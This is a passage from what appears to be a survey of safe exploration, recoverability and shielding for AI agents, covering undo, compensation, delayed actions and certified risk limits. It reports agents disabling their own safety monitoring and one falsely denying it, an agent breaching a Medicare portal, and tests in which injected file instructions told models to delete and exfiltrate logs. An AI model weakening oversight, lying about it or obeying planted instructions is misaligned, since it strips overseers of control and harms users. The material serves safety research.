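| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move |

The experiment doesn't test the theorem's guarantee, because it used β = 2 throughout. At that value, a quantity has about an 8% chance of lying below its lower bound if the model is right. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they aimed for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to the terrain, and they report on a single area. The comparison does show why an explorer needs both the safety test and the returnability test.

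### When the explorer doesn't know where moves lead

SafeMDP relies on a correct map of the possible moves. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), an earlier paper, covers explorers that are also uncertain about this map. The explorer starts with a probability for each way the world might work. The paper calls a plan *δ-safe* if an explorer recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least δ. A higher δ therefore means a safer plan, whereas in SafeMDP δ is the chance of failure.

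They give counterexamples to three simpler definitions. A list of safe states isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the explorer visits them. If a move strands the explorer one time in ten, making it twice leaves an 81% chance of getting home, but making it three times leaves only 73%. Nor is it enough for every possible world to contain a way back. If the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal, no single plan works in both.

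Averaging over the possible worlds can mislead as well. Suppose a door opens at every attempt in half of the worlds and never in the other half. The average model gives each attempt an independent 50% chance, so the door seems almost certain to open within ten attempts, but the true chance is still 50%. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) similarly proves that a planner that uses a neural network to predict the future can't avoid irreversible outcomes if it considers only the average of the possible futures.

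Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the chance of return, using the average model with a penalty wherever the possible worlds disagree. If a path leads home in half of the worlds and into a pit in the other half, the true chance of return is 50%. The penalty is also 50%, so the bound is zero and the explorer treats the path as useless. Any plan that passes this stricter test is δ-safe, but the explorer may miss other safe plans. The method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. Turchetta and colleagues object that the method must solve a large optimisation problem at every step, which SafeMDP avoids by treating safety and movement separately.

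Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, also learn the dynamics. They work with a *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a controller brings the system to rest at a chosen point. Their method collects data inside the part of this region that it has already certified. As the data narrow the range of possible dynamics, the method can certify more of the region.

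### Cars and drones

In SafeMDP, the agent moves between separate cells, but a car or drone moves continuously and can't stop or turn instantly. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to such systems when the dynamics are known and only the locations of the hazards are unknown. Before each measurement, the method plans a trip that starts in a safe set, passes through the place to be measured, and returns to the safe set within a fixed time. The lower bound on safety must be at least zero at every point on the trip.

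Their limit on the number of readings has a short proof. The method takes a reading only where the gap w between the upper and lower bounds is at least ε, so n readings contribute at least nε² to the sum of the squared gaps. The Gaussian process also puts a ceiling on this sum:

nε² ≤ w₁² + … + wₙ² ≤ C·βₙ·γₙ.

For commonly used models, βₙ·γₙ grows more slowly than n, so the inequality eventually fails and the readings must stop. If βₙ·γₙ grew like √n, halving ε would allow up to 16 times as many readings. Unlike SafeMDP's bound, this bound doesn't depend on the number of cells. In SafeMDP, halving the width of the cells on a flat map would make N about four times as large.

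Some systems can't explore safely up to the edge of a hazard. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere ahead. It has to get close to learn where the obstacle is, but by then it can't turn back. They exclude such systems with an assumption that many cars, wheeled robots and drones satisfy.

### What the proofs take for granted

SafeMDP and its continuous version must start from a safe region. This region can be as small as a single state where the system can remain, such as the database team's home state.

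These methods also need safety to vary smoothly, so that a reading in one state is evidence about neighbouring states. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, whose work on changing conditions builds on SafeMDP, explicitly exclude cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear suddenly. This is a serious obstacle for software. One command can list files while another, differing by a single character, deletes them, so a deployer may have no useful way to measure the distance between commands.

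Knowing the dynamics matters just as much. If the map shows a ramp where there is actually a second ledge, a trip from which the rover can't return will pass the returnability test.

Finally, the explorer has to follow the algorithm. The returnability test shows only that the explorer has a way back, but the growth rule requires that the overseer can bring the system back whatever the agent does. A shield could block moves out of the accepted region, but a disobedient explorer might still report false readings. On the small map, an exaggerated reading at C would lead SafeMDP to accept E even though E might be too soft. A deployer who uses such a method with an untrusted agent therefore needs measurements that the agent can't alter.

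### When safe ground becomes unsafe

An accepted region can also shrink with time. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) considers a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where a place that has enough light now may soon be dark. The rover must be able to reach a state that will be safe at the next step. A path back to the previous region isn't enough, because that region may no longer be safe.

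That makes the definition circular, since the present safe set depends on the next one. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with a cautious forecast that subtracts allowances for distance and elapsed time. Suppose firmness on the small map can fall by 0.25 an hour. A lower bound of 3 at B keeps B acceptable for four hours, but the forecast from the same reading is only 2 at C, so C needs its own reading almost immediately.

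In simulations of 100 random worlds where safety changed over time, an explorer that ignored the changes failed in 36 worlds, while one that accounted for them never failed. The explorer that accounted for the changes recognised only 43% of the safe states, but the other recognised even fewer, at 28%. In a simulation using real images of the Moon and covering about 15 days, ignoring the changes led to 17 unsafe actions, compared with none when the explorer accounted for them.

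### Why unaided exploration must risk traps

Without smoothness or other prior knowledge, an explorer can learn what an action does only by trying it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* always earns a reward of 1, and action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The worlds look identical until the agent acts. If the agent tries *a* first with probability *p*, its first action leads to the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second. Any agent therefore has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap in at least one of the worlds.

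Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that someone regularly resets the system. A common measure of success is *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a better policy. Some definitions compare the agent only with the best policy starting from its current state. Under these definitions, an agent in Kosoy's trap counts as successful because no policy could do better from there.

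In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are certain to behave optimally in the long run in any computable environment, judged from their current situation. If no course of action gives nearly perfect reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything. It therefore eventually causes any given event, unless it permanently loses the ability to do so. This includes its own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter regard that inability as a severe loss of ability.

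### Asking for help

A mentor who knows which actions are safe can help the agent learn this without risking the unsafe ones itself. In Kosoy's example, the agent lets an advisor act first. The advisor avoids the trap, and the agent learns from that choice which world it is in, so it needs no further help.

Kosoy extends this to any finite set of possible worlds with finitely many states and actions. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action. The agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that world for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in every world it still considers possible. If not, it lets the advisor choose. It also drops worlds that have become very unlikely.

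Let H be the number of steps over which rewards matter. The agent's average regret per step shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), and with high probability the number of times it delegates grows only in proportion to H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times as long, average regret falls to a tenth and the agent needs about ten times as much help in total. The agent can eventually outperform its advisor, even if the advisor rarely chooses the best action. Cohen and colleagues give a similar result for an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

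Real agents rarely meet the same state twice, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent apply a mentor's advice to similar situations. They assume that using advice from a situation at distance d adds at most L·d to the risk of catastrophe, where L is a constant. They prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent must in general either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

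The proof divides the range of possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

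The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent then mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but it asks the mentor at random times and whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the agent plans to take. In this case, Plaut and colleagues prove that the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The gap is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T, where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the agent asks less often over time.

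Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, go on to show that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. They compare the two from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The number of questions now grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and so does total regret, apart from a logarithmic factor. Leaving out constants, this gives the following share of steps with a question:

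| Quantities describing a situation (n) | Growth in questions | Share of the first million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 3% |
| 3 | T^0.875 | 18% |
| 10 | T^0.955 | 53% |
| 100 | T^0.995 | 93% |

With ten quantities, the share falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to provide reliably. And because the agent decides when to ask, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is unwilling to ask.

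## Which actions of a software agent can be undone?

A map of firm ground is enough to show whether a rover can drive home. A software agent's environment doesn't return to its earlier state by itself, so an overseer has to restore files, cancel orders or withdraw access. Each effect of the agent's actions needs its own method of reversal, so a deployer has to know which effects the overseer can undo to work out the recoverable region.

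The deployer also has to decide which states count as home. A better home set contains every state in which the agent's mistake is gone and other people's work is still there, rather than only the exact state from before the agent started. Restoring that exact state can erase a colleague's later work. In a file experiment in *Can You Undo It?*, restoring the original file exactly erased the later edit in all eight trials that had one.

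The paper sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for recovery can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

### Restoring a saved state

A *snapshot* is a copy of some files, a database or a whole machine at one moment. *Version control*, such as Git, keeps a history of changes to files so people can return to any recorded version. Both restore only what they recorded. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to recover from an agent's failed steps with Git's ordinary restore command. The command typically left 73 differences in the files, mostly because Git ignores new files until someone tells it to track them, and the task couldn't continue in any of 15 trials. A more thorough cleanup worked in 12 of 15, but failed where the agent had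 changed file permissions, which Git didn't fully restore.

An undo command can also remove the wrong change. The usual way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git is to go back one commit. *Can You Undo It?* found that when someone else had added a commit after the agent's, this removed the other person's commit and left the agent's in place. A *three-way merge* is safer because it compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. In the file experiment, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

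A *database transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A rollback discards all of these changes, but only if the transaction has not yet been committed. One database tool in the experiments committed every update before it returned, so a later rollback did nothing. An overseer who has saved the old value can still write it back, but should do so only if the current value is the one the agent wrote. In the tests, that check protected later changes to the same row.

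Resetting the agent itself does not change which of its actions can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context, the text it is working from, can always be restored to an earlier point, but the outside world can be restored only partly. An agent reset to before it sent an email may therefore send it again.

### Compensating for what nobody can restore

When the original state can't be restored exactly, another action may compensate for the effect, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. A *saga*, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987, pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

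*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent can cancel the flight for a refund and the hotel for a fee, but no compensating step can unsend the email. The deployer has to decide whether a state in which the company has lost the hotel fee still counts as recovered. As with Martin's lake, that depends on how much people are willing to pay for recovery.

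The recovery program in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries after a temporary fault, then prompts the language model for another way to do the step, and only then compensates for completed steps, starting with those that depend on other steps. *Mnemosyne* (2026) blocks any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one, such as a live order on a closed account.

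In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system that runs an agent's actions and lets a person keep or undo the results. They argue that people can judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it. A developer can supply an undo for each action, or a language model can write one. For databases and files, GoEX can first test the action and its undo on a small copy. For web services, it records whether an undo worked and uses that record next time. An undo written by the model can therefore fail the first time, which is acceptable for a chat message but not for a company's only backup. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits the agent's access, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues report no measurements of the system.

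*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that prepare for recovery in other ways. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans a task, and STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a list of everything done so far. POLAR itself looks for a way to undo each call before making it, and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule permitting an action with side effects should also name and authorize its compensation. It finds that current systems fall well short of this, and that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

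### Holding actions back

An overseer doesn't have to undo an email that hasn't been sent. Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, keeps an agent's file changes in a private copy and its messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single call. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarizes it and posts the summary to a team's chat. Each step looks routine, but the last one may leak the password. Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks with dangers of this kind. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks covered five types of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is weaker evidence about other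 risks.

Mohammadi and colleagues combine delay with compensation. Their system, Atomix, makes reservations at once and cancels them if the task fails, but it holds emails until everything else has succeeded. They tested it on customer-service tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind, compared with 0–7% for six alternatives. Replaying the task from a saved point did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test of irreversible actions, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid messages and sent all 500 valid ones. These results depend on someone correctly labelling which actions are irreversible.

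Delaying an action gives the overseer time to intervene while the system is still recoverable, as with the hosting provider's 48-hour wait before deletion. Delay can't help if the agent needs the action's real result, such as a customer's answer to a question, before it can continue.

### Can the agent clean up after itself?

Recovery also requires knowing what happened. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through, so trying again could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid.

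*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults at different points in business tasks. The results include only runs where the agent could do the task without a fault. With two commercial models and simple retrying, recovery succeeded in 78% of runs if the fault came before the change, but in only 21% if the change had gone through and the confirmation was lost. In four tasks where the fault struck partway through a change, simple retrying never worked. When every server could recognize and ignore a repeated request, recovery from lost confirmations rose to 97%. The models were the same, so most of the improvement came from the change to the servers.

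Agents also have trouble repairing their own mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and had other models continue from just after each one. It found a working fix for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Full recovery meant fixing the error and finishing the task without causing other damage and, where there was a user, telling them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Even for errors with a known fix, it fully recovered in only 54% of runs with a plan. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the ordinary success test had left the original error in place.

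Dokme and colleagues also looked for the point at which an error could no longer be fixed. In all nine cases where they could identify it exactly, that point was the mistaken action itself, so a review one step later would have been too late. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run, so a later review could have caught them.

### Effects with no way back

The table sorts some common effects by what an overseer can do about them:

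| Effect | Possible response | What may remain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited private file | Restore or merge a saved copy | Nothing | Reversible |
| Hotel booking | Cancel it | A fee | Compensable |
| Payment after settlement | Ask for the money back | A loss, if the recipient refuses | Compensable only with the recipient's help |
| Sent message | Send a correction | What the reader knows and has done | Often neither |
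| Leaked password | Replace it | Anything an intruder did first | Neither |
| Leaked personal data | Close the leak, warn people | Copies in other hands | Neither |
| Task passed to another program | Cancel it, if the overseer can | Work already done | Depends on the task |

*Can You Undo It?* sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, it puts 115 in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75. Of the other 73, 67 were rated harder to undo than in the draft.

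Reading a file changes nothing, but it can make a later action irreversible. Once an agent has read confidential data, any message it sends may leak them, so the state has to include what the agent has read. The paper tested a rule that requires approval for outgoing actions after the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of earlier attacks on an agent, this rule would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval only before writes. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the write-only rule would have made 1,895 approval requests, and the stricter rule only nine more. The stricter rule stopped more harmful actions entirely because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaks.

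In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Closing the portal to an agent stops further reading, but it can't undo what the agent has already read or passed on. The delay matters too, because nobody can warn patients or look for copies until they know about a breach.

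Other actions damage the overseer's ability to recover. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Someone can switch a monitor back on in seconds, but while it is off, the overseer may not know that anything needs repair, and may later lack the records to repair it. A calculation that assumes the monitor stays on therefore makes the recoverable region too large, as in the case of the overseer's removed password.

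### Why revoking a permission may not stop the work

In the game between agent and overseer, the agent can no longer take an action as soon as the overseer withdraws it. But in real systems there is often a delay between approving an action and carrying it out. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue. The market changes and the agent's trading limit falls, but the program that submits orders treats the old approval as final and sends the order anyway.

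Suppose the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 and has six orders of that size queued when its limit drops to $1,000. Unless something checks those orders against the new limit, the agent can still spend $60,000. The queue is therefore part of the state, and the agent's scope doesn't shrink until the queue is empty or someone cancels the remaining orders.

Shajari's remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority. The waiting order carries number 41, and cutting the limit raises the current number to 42. The program that submits orders compares the two numbers and refuses the order, which then needs a new approval. This check has to happen at the point where the action takes effect, because any earlier check leaves another gap between the check and the action. Shajari tested the method only on trading with a simulated broker.

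Restoring a saved copy of an agent can bring back permissions that the overseer has since withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) prevents this by giving the restored agent only the permissions that both the saved copy and the current rules allow. A program the agent starts can't receive more authority than the agent has. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an action took effect, the system doesn't repeat the action blindly. Zhang doesn't claim that the system can reverse effects on the outside world or stop a trusted recipient from passing data on.

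Whether delegated work can be undone also depends on who runs the program that received it. Romanchuk and Bondar count a component as inside an organization only if the organization can set its rules, halt it or revoke its access, and record its effects on the outside world. Another company's agent usually fails this test. An overseer can stop its own agent from sending that company more work, but it can't stop the work already sent. Unless the other company has agreed to cancel on request, a deployer should treat the handoff as irreversible.

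### Can anyone model the world well enough for proof?

A proof that the overseer can always recover is only as reliable as its model of what the agent's actions do. Researchers disagree about how much such models can cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. These parts correspond to the dynamics, the constraint set and the calculation of the guaranteed kernel. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach.

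Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model, not to the physical world. The most serious dangers, such as an engineered disease, depend on biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. A buyer also can't check a machine's safety by reading its proof, because someone still has to inspect the machine to confirm that it matches the model.

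Nora Ammann answered critics of the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The programme's supporters accept that every guarantee is relative to a model, as are the calculations behind bridges and aircraft. A proof at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so that a proof can cover many ways the world might work. This helps if the real world is among them, but covering a wide range can leave very little that can be proved safe. Similarly, on the race track, allowing for every rounding error sometimes left the kernel empty.

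*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) proves a result much like Franco and Gershenson's: no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. An overseer who can block forbidden actions doesn't need to predict them, so the harder cases are permitted actions that can do either good or harm. *SoK* gives the example of an agent allowed to read email, which can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to find password-reset links.

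Writing proofs has become much easier since 2024, because AI systems can now produce long ones that a computer can check. This helps with the verifier but doesn't make the world model more accurate. Some parts of a software agent's world are much easier to model accurately than others. Queues, access rights and backups, for example, are software with written rules. Proving that no message leaves an outbox without approval requires a model of the outbox and every route around it, while proving that a sent message will do no harm would require a model of everyone who might read it.

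## What has been guaranteed for language-model agents?

Even where a system follows written rules, a deployer may not know how often a tool fails or does something unexpected. Baheri and Wei estimate these probabilities from an agent's logs, then calculate an upper limit on the chance that an agent does permanent harm during a task. The limit holds for every agent behind their shield, including a hostile one.

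### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language model can base its next action on its whole transcript, and there are far too many possible transcripts to use in calculations. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. Four facts give at most 16 states. This list is an abstraction, as spawning weight was for the hake population. The actions are types of tool call, which the deployer splits further where the details matter for safety, so deleting a test file and deleting a production file would count as different actions.

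The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current facts and the action, not on anything else in the transcript.
- Permanent harm stays permanent, whatever anyone does next.
- The agent can always halt and hand over to a human, and halting does no harm.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

The shield is a fixed list of the actions permitted in each state. In the tests with language models, it blocked each forbidden call and prompted the model to try again, but halted the task when it blocked a fourth call in a row.

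### The most harmful permitted agent

Suppose for now that someone knows P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest chance of harm within the next k actions that any agent behind the shield could cause from state s. V₀ is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 otherwise. For any other state where the agent has not halted,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vₖ₋₁(s′).

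For example, an agent may call a cleanup tool up to ten times, and each call has a 1% chance of permanently destroying a record. With one call left, the risk is 1%. With two left, it is 1% + 99% × 1% = 1.99%, and with ten left it is 9.6%. An agent that remembers its whole transcript can't exceed these risks, because under the first assumption the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict what a call will do.

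Doyen and De Lara (2010) use a similar backward calculation in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*. At each step they choose the manager's safest action, whereas Baheri and Wei choose the agent's most harmful one.

The states where V is within a chosen risk budget are a probabilistic, finite-time version of the guaranteed kernel. With a budget of zero and no time limit, they would be the states from which no permitted sequence of actions can ever cause harm. That is the guaranteed kernel for an overseer who never makes repairs, as in this model, where the overseer acts only by choosing the shield beforehand.

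The model therefore covers whether an agent stays in acceptable states, but not whether it can return to an earlier one. An agent that removes a backup and then halts counts as safe, even if nobody can make another backup.

### Learning the probabilities from logs

The true probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei count what happened after each action in each state. They then allow for every set of probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies. The distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes, and its limit is

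radius = √( (2/n)·ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ) ).

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of possible outcomes, and R is the number of state–action pairs whose outcome is uncertain. δ is the allowed chance that the true probabilities lie outside the limit for at least one of these pairs.

The formula comes from a standard inequality. The chance that an estimate from n observations is off by a distance of η or more is at most (2ᵏ − 2)·e^(−nη²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ/R and solving for η gives the radius. Dividing δ by R makes the guarantee hold for all the pairs at once.

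The inequality requires a number of observations fixed in advance, but the number in an agent's logs can depend on the results. For example, an agent may stop using a tool after its first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore set a quota for each pair before looking at the logs and use exactly that many observations, starting with the earliest. If a pair has fewer observations than its quota, they allow any probabilities over its possible outcomes. An untried action is therefore treated as certain to cause harm if harm is one of its possible outcomes.

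The worst-case calculation now also takes the worst probabilities within the radius:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a and allowed probabilities q of Σ q(s′)·V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

A program finds the worst q by moving up to half the radius from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. The table applies this to the cleanup tool, assuming that exactly 1% of the logged calls destroyed a record, R = 200 and δ = 5%:

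| Logged calls | Highest allowed risk per call | Limit for ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 16% |

The true risk over ten calls would be about 9.6%. If the deployer accepts a risk of at most 20%, the shield must block the tool with 10,000 logged calls but can permit it with 100,000.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the true risk from every state is at most V̄ for every agent behind the shield. A deployer can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions, facts and environment stay the same. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead models an agent's behaviour as a chain of random steps between symbolic states and intervenes when it predicts danger. Its predictions need new data for a new agent, which may behave differently.

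The limit applies to one task. If the limit is 7.2% for each task, the chance of harm over ten tasks could be as high as 53%.

### Choosing what to forbid

A shield that permits only halting always meets the budget but is useless. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the limit falls within the budget. It gives priority to forbidding actions that carry a lot of risk and that a competent agent would seldom need. Baheri and Wei can use the same logs to choose and certify the shield, because the confidence sets describe the environment and are valid for every shield at once.

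This method doesn't always find the least restrictive shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a model with uncertain probabilities. Under mild assumptions, its shield allows every safe way of acting and no unsafe one. The shield tracks how much risk the agent is still allowed and adjusts which actions it permits, which a fixed list of permitted actions can't do. Suppose the agent is still allowed a 10% risk, and an action leads to a safe state or a risky one with equal probability. The shield can allow a 20% risk in the risky state if it allows none in the safe one, because the average is still 10%.

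The two methods also use different data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw a fixed number of samples for each state and action from a simulator, while Baheri and Wei use logs from ordinary work, in which some actions may be rare or absent.

### Checking the certificate on a grid

Baheri and Wei tested their certificate on a grid of 49 cells with a dangerous block of nine in the middle. The agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, and it slipped on 16% of its moves. They knew the true probabilities, so they could calculate the exact risk. Without a shield, the most harmful agent was almost certain to enter the block.

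From 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a shield with a certified risk limit of 7.2%, within a budget of 10%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the certified limit was valid but eight times the true value. An agent designed to do as much harm as possible entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

The confidence level is a probability over random samples of logs, so one dataset can't test it. Baheri and Wei drew 100 datasets of 2,500 episodes and another 100 of 12,000, and built a new shield from each. For all 200 shields, the true risk was within both the certified limit and the budget.

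The shield in the first test forbade 50.5% of state–action pairs, partly because the quotas discard surplus observations. If the program could have used every observation, it would have forbidden 25.5%.

### A small file system

The second test used a simulated file system described by four facts: whether the agent was in the protected directory, could write, had confirmation, and had made a destructive call. The agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do permanent harm either by giving itself access to production too early and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message.

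The 4,000 logged episodes came from a scripted agent that never did either. The table compares five shields built from its logs:

| Method | Calculated risk | Risk from a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid anything seen fewer than ten times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Treat observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certify only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
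| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that treated the frequencies as exact assigned the unseen dangers a probability of zero, so a hostile agent caused harm every time. The certificate for the logged agent was correct for that agent but offered no protection when a different agent took over.

Baheri and Wei's shield forbade only about four of the 96 pairs. A limit of zero can't come from the frequencies alone, because a finite log always leaves some uncertainty. The zero probably means that the shield had blocked every listed route to harm. If so, most of the protection came from the list of possible outcomes, which a person had written.

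They then put language models behind the same shield without changing it. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. With the scripted agent, that made seven controllers, each of which ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the models at the setting without randomness:

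| Agent | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. This result alone puts the average rate of harm below about 0.29% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, the largest model caused harm only when attacked, and the shield stopped every attack by blocking the deletion. The mid-sized model did better with the shield because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the shield halted it.

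These models are far weaker than current agents. The theorem doesn't depend on an agent's ability, but a more capable agent is more likely to find an effect that the deployer left off the list.

### More logs, wider scope

As the logs grow, the radius shrinks and the shield can permit more. For the first shield on the grid, the certified limit was 0.189 with 3,000 episodes, 0.072 with 12,000 and 0.023 with 120,000. With a budget of 0.10, a deployer would have had to reject that shield's set of permissions after 3,000 episodes but could have granted it after 12,000, with no change to the agent or the grid.

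The 200 datasets show the same effect. The average certified limit was almost the same for the small and large datasets, at 0.076 and 0.074. But the average true risk rose from 0.002 for the small datasets to 0.008 for the large ones, because the shields built from more data forbade fewer actions.

Unlike promotion by track record, this kind of growth depends on what can be learned about the tools from the logs, not on how well the agent has behaved. A badly behaved agent's logs are just as useful for finding out what a tool does, and the wider scope is just as safe for the agent that replaces it.

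However, a forbidden action produces no new logs. If the shield blocks the cleanup tool after 1,000 calls, the count stays at 1,000 and the tool stays blocked. Further observations must come from elsewhere, such as a test copy of the system or calls that people make. They are useful only if each outcome is as likely in those calls as when the agent uses the tool.

### Why repeated certificates need extra care

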